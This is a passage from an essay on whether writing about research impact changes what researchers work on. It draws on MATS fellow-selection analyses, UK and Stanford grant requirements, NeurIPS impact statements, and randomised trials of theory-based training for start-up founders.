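The only statistics on how plan grades relate to anything else come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of how the programme selects fellows. It is dated 10 May 2026 and draws on MATS's internal records, such as mentors' evaluations, but names no author. Remarks in the notes, such as "Saved to project memory", suggest that an AI assistant did at least part of the work, and nothing indicates that MATS's staff checked or endorsed the results.

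The analysis also shows signs of carelessness. It describes the summer 2026 cohort as having already run, although the programme was due to start in June. It expands FRP as "Final Research Plan", while MATS's announcement calls it a Fellow Research Plan and places it mid-programme. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the text puts the share of variance explained at under 25 percent in every cohort, but the table gives 34 percent for one cohort and 26 percent for another. The figures on research plans may be right, but they need checking against the records before anyone relies on them.

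Those figures are in MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, where both abbreviations stand for the research plan. For each of three cohorts, the analysis ranks fellows by plan grade and by their mentors' evaluations, then measures the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Cohort | Fellows | Correlation with mentors' evaluations | 95% interval (calculated here) |
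|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72 | 0.23 | −0.002 to 0.44 |
| 8 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 |
| 9 | 86 | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.27 |

Even the largest correlation, 0.23, could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.44, which only just includes zero, and because 0.23 is rounded, the exact lower end could be slightly above or below zero. The usual method converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.234 here, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√69 = 0.120. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.002 to 0.470 for z, which is then converted back to the interval for r.

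The three results together fit a weak positive correlation of about 0.13. The analysis emphasises the decline from 0.23 to 0.06, and that the newest and most ambitious grading scheme agrees least with mentors. But if the true correlation were the same in both cohorts, chance would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time.

The correlations with publications are closer to zero. The analysis uses two measures, whether a fellow had published anything since the programme and how many papers. The correlations are 0.08 and 0.03 for cohort 7, −0.03 and −0.04 for cohort 8, and 0.04 and 0.04 for cohort 9. The analysis describes them as "generally positive", although two of the six are negative and none is distinguishable from zero. It was also far too early to assess cohort 9's publications, because the cohort's closing symposium had taken place only six weeks before the date of the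 analysis. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the share of that cohort with a publication as 14 percent.

Better data of this kind still wouldn't show whether writing changed anyone's project, because a grade measures the quality of the document. A fellow who realises while writing that her project is pointless might start another and submit a hurried plan for it that scores 55, while a fellow who keeps the project his mentor assigned might defend it elegantly and score 90. The mentors' evaluations don't help either, because they average ratings of a fellow's skill, execution, knowledge and commitment to the mission, and mentors who rate a fellow highly on one tend to do so on all four. Correlations near zero could occur whether the writing redirected half the cohort or nobody.

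### Keeping the plan as a "forcing function"

According to the analysis, MATS should not use plan grades in place of mentors' evaluations, but the plan is worth keeping as a "forcing function", something that makes people do what they would otherwise put off. This is plausible, because some fellows neglected the plan when little depended on it, and many would probably never write one without a deadline and a grade.

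But none of the evidence in the analysis bears on this advice. The analysis starts from the premise that if grades don't correlate with mentors' evaluations or publications, the grading is "essentially noise" and MATS should reconsider whether it is worthwhile. The correlations turn out to be weak or absent, yet the plan is kept for a reason that nobody tested. (Turner's work on impact measures continued in much the same way.) The requirement does make fellows spend a day on their assumptions, but it is doubtful that it makes them reach a decision when the project is half finished and the plan's reader controls their next year.

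Former fellows' accounts give little support to the idea that such exercises are what they gained from MATS. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* summarises an optional survey of 123 former fellows, who most often credited the programme with connections and a stronger CV, rather than skills it had taught them directly.

### Selecting people who already agree

MATS may influence what people work on more through admissions than through the plan. Applicants for summer 2026 had to rank a set of AI risks and were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with whether any mentor's group put the applicant on its list of candidates. Among the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, 3.8 percent made a list, compared with 15.1 percent of the highest-scoring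 fifth. The score predicted who made a list with an AUROC of 0.646.

The analysis attributes most of this to earlier stages of selection, which removed many low scorers before mentors saw them. Its own figures don't fit this explanation well. Among the 791 applicants for empirical research who reached the last stage, the AUROC was still 0.612, so most of the association remained.

The theory-of-change score in this analysis measures agreement about which risks matter, and nobody had to explain how a project would reduce them. Mentors may prefer people who share their priorities, or applicants who know the field well may both give the reference order and do better research. Either way, the people who get in are more likely to agree with the reference order before they start writing their plans. Such a cohort could produce many projects aimed at the same few threats, each with a sound theory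 of impact, even if the writing never changed anyone's mind.

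## What happened when funders and conferences made scientists write about impact?

MATS fellows write their research plans halfway through a project, for readers who grade the plans. Funders and a large AI conference have made many more scientists write about impact, at other stages and for other readers. Between 2009 and 2020, applicants to the UK's research councils had to explain who would benefit from their work, and some academics told an interviewer that this meant making things up. At Stanford University, a panel holds back grant money until it is satisfied with what researchers have written about their project's risks to society. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent said this process had influenced their project's design.

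Writing about impact seems to change research more when someone responds early enough for the scientist to act on it. The evidence is weak, though, because the arrangements differ in many other ways. People also mostly reported changing how they carried out a project, and hardly ever which project they chose.

| Arrangement | When scientists write or talk about impact | Who responds | Can they demand changes? |
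|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways to Impact, UK, 2009–2020 | With the grant application | Reviewers and a funding panel | Unclear: at least one council had no agreed standard |
| Broader impact statement, NeurIPS conference, 2020 | With the finished paper | Reviewers, plus ethics reviewers for a few papers | Only over serious ethical concerns |
| Ethics and Society Review, Stanford, from 2020 | With the grant application, and again if the panel has concerns | A panel of academics from several fields, after scientific review but before the money arrives | Yes |
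| Socio-technical integration research | Regularly, during the research | An outsider who spends time in the laboratory | No, but they can keep asking |

Pathways to Impact was about benefits. The other three arrangements are mainly about harm and ethics, so they test only something close to a theory of impact.

### Two pages on who would benefit

The British requirement goes back to a 2006 report by Peter Warry, which recommended that the research councils consider an application's potential for impact. The councils first asked for "impact plans" in 2007, according to *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility* (Chubb, 2017), a doctoral thesis on how academics responded to the requirement. Critics objected that nobody can predict the impact of research before doing it. In 2009 the councils replaced the plans with the less prescriptive Pathways to Impact.

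According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants wrote a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how, and a two-page attachment on how they would engage with people outside universities. They could request money for this work, such as running public events or working with a company. The councils said they wanted to know about these activities and weren't asking applicants to predict impact. Applicants who saw no route to impact could explain why, and officially weren't penalized. Scientific excellence remained the main criterion, but Chubb writes that a good statement could decide close cases.

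The form covered only part of a theory of impact. Applicants had to explain who would benefit, how, and what they would do to bring it about, but not what had to be true for the benefit to follow. The two researchers with the invented probe could have named the company's security team, promised it a workshop and filled both pages without mentioning that a simpler code reader might catch just as many flaws.

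The statement also came late if it was meant to affect the choice of project. Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela (2020), in *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements*, point out that researchers have typically settled how to frame the problem by the time they write a proposal, though they can still change their methods. The framing limits what they can sensibly do next. A team that treats the "smart city" as a sociological problem, for instance, can't coherently propose a computer science framework for it.

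Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela still thought that reviewers could tell which impact statements were serious. They suggested checking whether future users' questions and knowledge had shaped the early stages of the project, so that the later stages depended on them. A researcher who starts with a question from users and collects data with their help is more committed to producing something they can use than one who promises to send them a summary. But if that is right, most of the effect on the research comes from conversations with users before the proposal, and the statement only gives reviewers evidence that those conversations took place.

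### Stories for the funder

Jennifer Chubb interviewed 51 mid- or late-career academics, 30 at a British university and 21 at an Australian one, mostly between 2011 and 2013. (Australia's main research funder asked applicants for a similar statement.) She wanted people who had applied for grants. In Britain she chose from a research office's list of more than 500 names, which included unsuccessful applicants, and tried to cover a range of subjects. In Australia the research office suggested whom to approach. She then grouped the interviewees' answers by theme.

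Many of them spoke openly about inventing or inflating impact. A British professor of chemistry told her, "If I want to do basic science, I have to tell you lies." An Australian philosopher said it was virtually impossible to write a grant application without lying. A soil scientist thought people in subjects like pure mathematics could "spin some yarn" about how their work fitted into the bigger picture, which she considered imaginative rather than dishonest. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) called the result "impact sensationalism" and blamed it on fierce competition for money.

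The complaints came mostly from researchers in theoretical subjects, who found the question about impact hardest to answer, and some of them made up their answers. Applied researchers often found it easy, because they had chosen their work for its usefulness or because their industrial funders already required results. An Australian health scientist said that she did everything because it might make a difference to children's health. Writing an impact statement probably didn't change her choice of project, and she had no need to invent anything.

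A British computer scientist explained how an honest researcher might do this. She saw the research and the pathway to impact as quite separate, and wasn't sure that the integrity of one extended to the other. This separation would also stop the writing from affecting the research, because a researcher who doesn't regard the impact statement as part of the project has no reason to change the project when an assumption in the statement is false.

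A few interviewees did describe effects on the research itself, but not ones that advocates of theories of impact would want. An Australian professor of languages said part of a project was "tacked on" because it might attract funding, though he didn't believe it had any real connection with the rest. He thought this would probably weaken the project. A British sociologist said his team would have worked harder on a basic piece of research if outside partners who wanted an end result hadn't been involved. A mathematician in Britain pointed out that impact requirements affect what research gets done because the projects that get funded are the ones that get done. That would change the mix of projects without changing any researcher's mind.

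These interviews can't show how common invention was. Many of the remarks were about colleagues, and both universities were research-intensive, so the pressure to win grants may have been unusually high. Chubb worked on research impact at a British university at the time, which may have made people more forthcoming or more eager to complain. Still, the people who said they had lied were probably telling the truth, because that is embarrassing to admit.

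Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, disputed this picture. Chubb and Watermeyer's *Impact sensationalism* reports his comments that a small number of proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers are good at spotting what is fictitious. Reviewers did tell one of Chubb's British biologists that his statement was a bit exaggerated. A lecturer in languages who reviewed applications found that applicants either ignored the question and wrote about influencing their colleagues, or wrote something she didn't believe. So reviewers sometimes noticed the fiction, but that does little for the applicant if it leads only to a remark in the feedback.

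### Why the UK dropped the statements

Richard Holliman chaired a review of how the requirement was working at the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which funds much of Britain's astronomy and particle physics. Holliman (2018) reports in *Pathways to excellence in public engagement* that researchers were confused about whether they needed a good plan to get funded. Reviewers assessed the plans inconsistently, with no clear idea of what was acceptable. Panels gave priority to what they considered genuine research, and applicants adapted by not asking for money for impact activities. There was little sign that anyone managed the plans once the research had begun.

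Holliman's group recommended earlier and more thorough planning, with constructive feedback from panels with access to relevant expertise. The British arrangement lacked roughly these features, which Stanford's later had. The council had little time to try the recommendations because the requirement ended within a year and a half.

In *Impact ‘agenda’ or impact ‘phantom’?*, Richard Watermeyer, Chubb's co-author, reports worse accounts from academics and from the university staff who support public engagement. They said that some applicants filled in the section automatically or left it to impact specialists who worked as ghost-writers, that funders failed to follow up the claims, and that researchers often spent the money for impact on other things. Applicants who left the writing to someone else couldn't have changed their minds by doing it. The people he spoke to also said that the demand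 for tangible results had led some academics who were already engaged with the public to favour research that was sure to produce them. Watermeyer gives no numbers, and these people may have been the most frustrated.

In January 2020, Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement* reported that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the councils, planned to abolish the separate statements. According to the memo, the statements had helped to change research culture, but in most cases the information in them did not "enable us to make better funding decisions". The quotation comes from the website Social Science Space's introduction to Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela's article. The official notice, *Pathways to Impact* (2020), included the praise but not the point about funding decisions. According to the notice, UKRI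 was removing the statements to cut bureaucracy, and a separate section was no longer needed because researchers now considered impact throughout their applications.

Neither half of the memo shows whether writing about impact changed what researchers worked on. A statement that didn't help a funder choose between applications may still have helped the applicant choose a project. A change of culture might mean that researchers picked different questions, or only that they learned to talk about impact and to budget for a public lecture. UKRI gave no figures in the notice to show which. Watermeyer's contacts repeatedly told him that outside pressure had influenced academics' attitudes and behaviour much less than official accounts claimed.

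After 1 March 2020, applicants still had to consider impact, but they wrote about it in the main case for their research. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council stopped treating impact as a separate criterion, and reviewers judged the approach to impact together with the scientific methods. This may make it harder for applicants to treat impact as a separate piece of storytelling, but reviewers may also miss a weak account of impact among the methods.

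### What reviewers can judge

In *How to evaluate ex ante impact?*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2020) analysed reviewers' comments on impact statements in applications to a programme of Science Foundation Ireland, the country's main funder of science at the time. Reviewers preferred short-term, tangible benefits, especially commercial ones. Their comments were more concrete and detailed on what applicants planned to do than on the results that were supposed to follow. They also often discussed scientific impact, although the impact section was meant for economic and social benefits.

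Some reviewers said they couldn't assess long-term impact because it depended on what the research found. Reviewers of alignment research would have the same problem. A reviewer of the invented probe could say whether the researchers had a realistic plan for getting access to a large model, but not whether the probe would one day prevent a disaster. If alignment reviewers behave like the Irish ones, they will give useful feedback on the next few steps and very little on long-term impact. They may also push researchers towards projects with quick, visible uses.

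Ma concluded that funders should stop asking exploratory researchers to predict their impact and instead assess the process, including planned activities and existing partnerships. She thought an impact statement could work much like a business plan in programmes meant to produce patents or other products. Chubb's interviewees would probably have lied less if funders had followed this advice. But funders would also have stopped asking the question that advocates of theories of impact most want people to ask, which is whether the project is worth doing if everything goes to plan.

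### NeurIPS asks after the research is done

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering possible harms and benefits. Because the papers were already finished, even a sincere author who discovered a serious problem could only describe it, alter part of the paper, or withdraw months of work. Reviewers could not reject a paper just because the statement was poor.

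Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from that year's papers for *AI Ethics Statements* and concluded that such requirements need better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found that the statements varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Some recommended ways to prevent future harm. Such recommendations may be sensible, but an author can make them easily and without changing the research.

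*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey that asked authors what they thought of the requirement and what writing the statement had been like. There is no well-known case of an author dropping or redirecting a project because of the statement. It might have influenced people's next projects, but finding out would have required following the authors for a year or two and comparing them with others.

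Ethics reviewers had more power to change papers. The conference's programme chairs report in *What we learned from NeurIPS 2020 reviewing process* that 13 of roughly 9,500 submissions went to ethics review. The conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as thoroughly rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic dataset. The authors made these changes because someone with power over publication objected, and the changes affected only about one submission in a thousand.

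NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact section with a checklist in 2021. One question was whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, and they could answer no. The checklist takes less effort and leaves less room for invented stories, but it is even less likely to make a researcher reconsider a finished project.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022) proposed something closer to a theory of impact in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Researchers would fill in an "x-risk sheet" and attach it to their paper, explaining how the work is meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI and whether it would also make AI systems more capable in general. The sheet's questions about indirect effects and fragile results would be useful at the start of a project, but researchers have usually finished the work by the time they fill it in for a paper. The sheet also seems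 to have appeared in only a handful of papers, mostly ones that Hendrycks helped to write.

### Stanford makes the money wait

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place before researchers receive their grant. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme at the university write a short statement about the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. The programme first judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends those it wants to fund to the review. Academics from several disciplines then read the statements and either let the grant go ahead or explain their concerns, in which case the researchers must respond before they receive the money.

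In that year the panel considered 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme, 35 of them for smaller "seed" grants. It followed up with the researchers on 10 of those 35 (29 percent). Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and whether datasets represented the people they were supposed to. A researcher who hears such a concern at the proposal stage can still collect different data or bring in another partner, whereas a NeurIPS author would have had to redo the work.

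All the researchers who answered the evaluation's survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The 58 percent figure is the most encouraging from any of the four arrangements, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 percent, which is consistent with 15 of 26 people. The people who ran the review also evaluated it, and researchers who hoped for more grants from the university had some reason to answer favorably. "Influenced" could also cover changes as different as a new dataset and an extra paragraph about privacy.

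The panel's purpose is to make projects safer, so it had no particular reason to tell researchers to work on something else. By the time it saw a proposal, the applicants had chosen the topic and the grant programme had approved it. Even if all 15 researchers were right that the review influenced their projects, they may have changed those projects without choosing different ones. Stanford has since extended the review to other grant programmes, which suggests people there find it useful but doesn't show what researchers would have done without it.

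### An outsider in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, who studies how science policy works in practice, developed socio-technical integration research, which depends more on talking than on writing. Someone trained in the humanities or social sciences spends several weeks in a laboratory and regularly asks the scientists about their decisions. Following a simple protocol, the scientist describes an upcoming decision, then the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes. At a later meeting they go over what happened, which often leads to another decision.

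Fisher first tried this in Roop Mahajan's nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. In one of the changes he reported, a researcher switched to a different catalyst for growing carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. By Fisher's account, the conversation brought health and environmental considerations into a choice that might otherwise have been purely technical, and then turned to other suitable materials before the researcher made the switch.

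Timing probably mattered a great deal, because the question came up while the choice was still open and trying another catalyst was much easier than starting a new project. Fisher also had no power to withhold money or reject a paper, so an outsider can apparently influence a decision without a veto. He only had to be there regularly and ask what else the researcher might do, and the British form involved neither.

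The nanotube project continued, so this too was a change within a project. The laboratory had agreed to let Fisher in, and scientists who welcome such a visitor are probably more willing than most to reconsider what they do. The researcher might also have changed the catalyst a month later for technical reasons, and there was no comparison case without Fisher to test this.

### Is it the feedback, the timing or something else?

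The four arrangements could perhaps be ranked by how early scientists get a response and how seriously they have to take it. NeurIPS authors wrote last and mostly got no useful reply, and the exercise had little visible effect on their work. British applicants wrote earlier, for readers who had no clear standard. Stanford's researchers and Fisher's nanotube scientists got specific questions while they could still act on them, and both groups reported changes. On this reading, the MATS research plan comes rather late, although someone does read it. A private theory of impact may be written early enough, but nobody else responds to it.

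Four cases can't establish that feedback and timing made the difference, because the cases also differ in almost every other way. Stanford's panel was early and responsive, but it also controlled the money, and researchers might have made the same changes if they had been given a list of conditions and written nothing. Its applicants worked on AI when AI ethics was constantly in the news, while Chubb's interviewees included people in subjects far from any obvious use, such as pure mathematics. Naming a possible harm and adding a safeguard is also much easier than showing that a project will do good, so questions about harm may produce more changes regardless of who asks them.

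The evaluators also differed. Fisher and the Stanford group were studying their own methods and looked for changes they had helped bring about. Chubb studied a requirement someone else had imposed and asked academics how they felt about it, which was bound to draw complaints. If she had asked Stanford's question, whether the requirement had influenced the project's design, the Australian professor of languages could truthfully have said yes, because the project included a part tacked on to attract funding.

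## What do trials and studies of planning show about writing a theory before acting?

The studies of funders and conferences had no comparison group, so they cannot show what the same scientists would have done without the writing. Management researchers have run controlled trials with people starting businesses. Since 2016, Arnaldo Camuffo and Alfonso Gambardella of Bocconi University in Milan and their colleagues have randomly assigned founders to different courses, one of which teaches them to state a theory of why their idea should work and then test it. Across 759 ventures, this course raised the share that closed by about 10 percentage points compared with a very similar course that left out the theory.

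No alignment organisation has evidence this strong that such an exercise makes people stop what they are doing. But the founders learned to test their theories as well as state them, and an instructor commented on their work. None of the published trials compared groups that differed only in writing.

### What the founders learned

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues reported the first trial in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020). They recruited 116 Italian start-ups by advertising a general course on starting a business, to avoid attracting only people who liked the idea of working like scientists. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, none of the founders had tested their idea much.

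Both groups attended the same number of sessions on the same topics. They learned to fill in the business model canvas, a chart with nine boxes for things like customers, costs and revenue. They also learned to interview customers, run surveys and compare two versions of a product. The Innovation Growth Lab says about 80 percent of the content was shared in this trial and three later ones. The shared content included the value of experiments and the possibility of changing direction.

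The comparison group used the canvas to get an overview of the business and could apply the other techniques however they liked. The theory group had to explain why the elements of the canvas would create value for customers and how they were connected. They derived hypotheses from this theory that could turn out to be false, designed tests of them, and revised their beliefs based on the results.

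They also learned to decide in advance what result would count. The researchers' column on the economics site VoxEU describes Inkdome, a start-up planning a search engine for tattoo artists. Its founders wrote down four hypotheses: that people with tattoos use different artists, that they search for them online, that this takes time, and that they find all the information they need online. They would go ahead only if interviews with 50 potential customers supported all four at a threshold of 60 percent. The first three passed, but the fourth failed because people couldn't find out which artists were reliable. The founders dropped the search engine and turned to an online service that advises people on choosing an artist.

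Inkdome does well on the tests of order and content, since the founders wrote the assumption down first and acted because it failed. But the researchers chose the example to illustrate their method, and most founders' decisions were probably less tidy. According to the same column, founders without the training tend to ask customers questions like "Do you like our idea?", and the answers rarely give them a clear reason to stop.

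### Ten more closures in every hundred

The first trial was too small to support firm conclusions. Of the 59 start-ups in the theory group, 24 closed, compared with 20 of the 57 in the comparison group. Nineteen start-ups in the theory group changed direction at least once, as did 11 in the comparison group. If the training had no effect, chance would still produce a difference in direction changes at least this large about one time in nine.

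The researchers therefore repeated the trial in Milan in 2017, in Turin in 2018 with technology start-ups, and in London in 2019 with a broader group that included more established small firms. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined all four trials. Research assistants telephoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. They recorded a "radical pivot" when a founder reported a major change in what the business offered or whom it served.

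The table shows the difference between the theory group and the comparison group. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Ventures | Closures, percentage points | Radical pivots per venture | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (0.65) | +0.26 (0.02) | +€10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (0.04) | +0.01 (0.86) | +€1,517 (0.14) |
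| Turin 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (0.08) | −0.47 (0.19) | +€3,254 (0.03) |
| London 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (0.04) | −0.04 (0.59) | +€12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 (0.001) | −0.05 (0.49) | +€6,999 (0.03) |

The effect on closures is the most convincing. About 34 percent of all the ventures closed during follow-up, and the rate was 9.8 points higher in the theory group, which works out to roughly 39 closures per 100 ventures in that group and 29 per 100 in the comparison group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 16 points.

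As in the invented lottery, most of the people who changed course would have done so anyway. About 29 of the 39 founders who closed their ventures would have closed them without the training, assuming it didn't also keep open some ventures that would otherwise have closed.

Some of the extra closures may be ventures that would have closed later anyway. Most start-ups fail eventually, and the researchers stopped calling after 16 months at most, so ventures in the comparison group may have closed for the same reasons after the calls ended. Even then, giving up a bad idea sooner saves the founder time.

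In the first trial, in 2016, the theory group pivoted (changed direction) more often, but this didn't replicate in the later trials. Across all four trials, the training raised the share of ventures that pivoted exactly once by 8.3 percentage points (p = 0.003) and lowered the share that pivoted more than twice by 3.7 points (p = 0.001). It had no clear effect on whether founders pivoted at all. Camuffo and colleagues describe this as more focused pivoting. Founders with a theory may have found a better idea sooner, and the researchers report that theory-trained founders who pivoted did best if they pivoted only once. But this pattern appeared only after the original finding had failed to replicate, so it needs to be confirmed with new data.

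The revenue result is the weakest of the three. Revenue ranged from nothing at many start-ups to almost €1.5 million at one. A rough calculation from this spread, which treats the founders as independent, gives a standard error of about €6,000 for a difference of €7,000, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers get a smaller standard error because they group founders by instructor, a method that can be unreliable when there are few groups. By the same rough calculation, chance would not easily explain the effect on closures.

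The London trial is another reason for caution. The theory group earned about €12,000 more on average, but Novelli and Spina (2024) also analysed the trial using the logarithm of revenue, which gives less weight to a few very successful firms. On that measure the theory group did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant. Founders with well-developed businesses gained from the training, while those with less developed businesses earned less than similar founders in the comparison group.

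A higher closure rate is good only if the right ventures closed. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024) studied this among 382 founders from the second Milan trial and the Turin trial. *Unleashing the value of a “scientific approach” to entrepreneurship* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz, 2026) summarises their findings. Theory-trained founders were better at recognising what their projects were worth and lowered their expectations faster before closing. They also came up with more new ideas and launched a larger share of their projects. This suggests that the course did more than discourage people.

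### Why would a theory make people stop?

The researchers explain the closures with a simple model. A founder estimates the probability that her current idea will succeed and goes ahead if it is above some threshold. If it is below, she moves to another idea that she expects to pass, or closes the venture if she has none.

Having a theory could affect how often she closes in two ways. It could help her rank her ideas and start with the best, which would make her close less often. It could also make her more aware of what might go wrong, which would raise her threshold and make her close more often. Suppose she gives her current idea a 55 percent chance of success and expects her next one to have a 45 percent chance. She goes ahead if her threshold is 50 percent but closes if it is 60 percent. Since closures rose, the researchers conclude that the higher threshold mattered more. They developed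 this explanation after seeing the results and say they have not tested it directly.

Their earlier explanation, in the VoxEU column, was that the training makes founders' predictions more precise. It shows more clearly how stopping could be a mistake. Suppose an idea costs €1.15 to try and will turn out to be worth −€1, €1 or €3. The founder wouldn't go through with a loss, so the worst outcome counts as zero. A founder without a theory might put the probabilities at 25, 50 and 25 percent, which makes the idea worth 0.50 × €1 + 0.25 × €3 = €1.25, so she tries it. A founder with a theory is surer of the middle outcome. If she puts the probabilities at 5, 90 and 5 percent, the idea is worth only €1.05 to her and she drops it. (The probabilities here are invented, but the outcomes and the cost come from the column.)

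She was right to drop it if her probabilities were closer to the truth, and the model is built on the assumption that they were. The researchers accept that this assumption could be wrong. In their column, they say that founders might limit themselves to ideas the method can assess, while a naive founder who overrates the chance of a huge success might occasionally achieve one. Ngo had much the same worry about basic science.

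### Which part of the training does the work?

The four trials can't show whether more founders closed their businesses because they stated a theory, tested it or got feedback. Both groups wrote about their businesses by filling in a canvas. Instructors also gave the theory group different feedback, telling them whether their tests matched their hypotheses. The instructors knew which group they were teaching and might have taught one with more conviction, although the researchers supervised the sessions.

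The course also changed founders' thinking less than its name suggests. Research assistants interviewed founders by phone and scored their use of theories, hypotheses and tests from 0 to 5. The training raised the average score by about a third of a point. Camuffo and colleagues estimate that one extra point would increase the probability of closing by 28 percentage points, but this estimate holds only if the course affected closing entirely through what the scale measures. Founders might also have closed because eight weeks with a sceptical instructor lowered their confidence.

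A trial in Tanzania comes closer to isolating the effect of the theory. In *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*, Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025) assigned 151 agricultural entrepreneurs to one of two courses, each with six half-day sessions. Both courses taught them to turn assumptions into falsifiable hypotheses, interview customers and try out a cheap version of the product. Only one taught them to begin with a "theory-of-value", an account of why a problem exists, what could solve it and how the parts of the business depend on each other.

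The two courses used the same teaching example, an entrepreneur in Dar es Salaam who wants people to cook with bottled gas instead of charcoal. In the evidence course, she lists her assumptions and checks them one at a time, and learns from interviews that families want to cook faster while single people want cheap and easy meals. In the theory course, she first asks why people use charcoal. They may not know that gas is cleaner, be unable to afford it, or have nowhere to buy it. Each explanation calls for a different business. If the problem is cost, she should survey poorer households about what they can pay. If it is distribution, she should talk to transport companies. Testing shows that people could afford gas but not a full cylinder at once, so she changes the plan to let them pay as they go.

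Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference in closures between the two courses, though the theory course should have led to more if explaining why an idea should work makes people give up bad ideas. They suggest that both courses gave founders useful information about whether to continue. This fits the DeepMind case, where the team stopped because of its experimental results. But the trial had only about 75 founders in each group. If the closure rate was like that in Europe, the margin of error would be around 15 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed an effect as large as the one in the four earlier trials.

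The theory did seem to affect what the Tanzanian founders changed and how much they earned. Theory-trained founders were more likely to change the core of the business and its day-to-day operations together, as someone would after seeing that pay-as-you-go gas needs a different kind of cylinder. The 2026 commentary by Camuffo and colleagues reports a difference of 21 points (p = 0.08). It also reports gains of $1,494 in profit (p = 0.008) and $1,548 in revenue (p = 0.148), so only the profit result is clear. The commentary's table isn't entirely reliable, since it lists a p-value of 0.008 for the revenue result of the four European trials, while the original paper lists 0.030.

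A newer and much larger study also favours having a theory. In *Causal Reasoning and Performance*, Camuffo, Gambardella and Jannace (2025) studied 1,556 founders in eight countries, comparing those who learned both theory and experimentation with those who learned only experimentation and with a third group. The founders who learned theory had 1.7 times the cumulative sales growth of either other group, while experimentation alone brought no significant short-term benefit. This is evidence that a theory helps people do better, but it doesn't show that the theory made them abandon or replace their projects, because founders can increase sales by running the same business better.

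So the part of the training that raises sales may not be the part that leads founders to close their businesses. Valentine, Novelli and Agarwal (2024) found a hint that theorising and experimenting work together. In interviews from the London trial, founders who scored highly on both were more likely to pivot exactly once than those who scored highly on only one. But this is a correlation, since the founders chose how much of each to do.

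The content of a course also matters. In an Italian trial with 308 founders, Gambardella and Messinese (2025) compared the theory-and-testing course with a general course and with one on "effectuation", which teaches founders to start from the means and contacts they already have. Compared with the general course, the theory-and-testing course raised closures by 6.4 points, while effectuation seems to have lowered them by 5.3, though that estimate is less certain. Structured thinking about a project can therefore make people more likely to continue it. An alignment researcher who writes a theory of impact by asking what good her existing skills could do may be doing something closer to effectuation than to theory-and-testing.

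All these trials come from a small network of researchers who developed the method and want it to succeed. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge this and ask others to test the method. Reassuringly, they registered the four European trials in advance and published results that contradicted their first paper. None of the trials compared founders who wrote a theory down with founders who worked out the same theory in conversation, so the effect of the writing itself is unknown.

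### Plans that help founders survive, or that nobody reads

Before these trials, most research on whether founders should plan compared those who had written a business plan with those who hadn't. In *Does Business Planning Facilitate the Development of New Ventures?* (2003), Frédéric Delmar and Scott Shane followed 223 new Swedish ventures and found that those whose founders planned were less likely to disband and developed products faster.

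This appears to contradict the trials, where the theory group closed more often. Delmar and Shane treat survival as a benefit of planning, whereas Camuffo's group treats many closures as a benefit of the training. Both could be right, because a conventional business plan sets out how to make the idea work and helps founders carry it out, while Inkdome's four hypotheses set out what would show that the idea didn't work. The MATS research plan is more like the business plan because it doesn't require a stopping rule.

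Other Swedish research found much less benefit. In *Institutional Forces and the Written Business Plan* (2004), Benson Honig and Tomas Karlsson studied 396 people who were starting businesses. Whether they wrote a plan depended a good deal on outside pressure and on what others in their industry did, and the plans didn't make their businesses noticeably more profitable. In *Judging a Business by Its Cover* (2009), Karlsson and Honig followed six new firms for several years. The founders wrote plans because others expected them to, then rarely reread or updated the plans.

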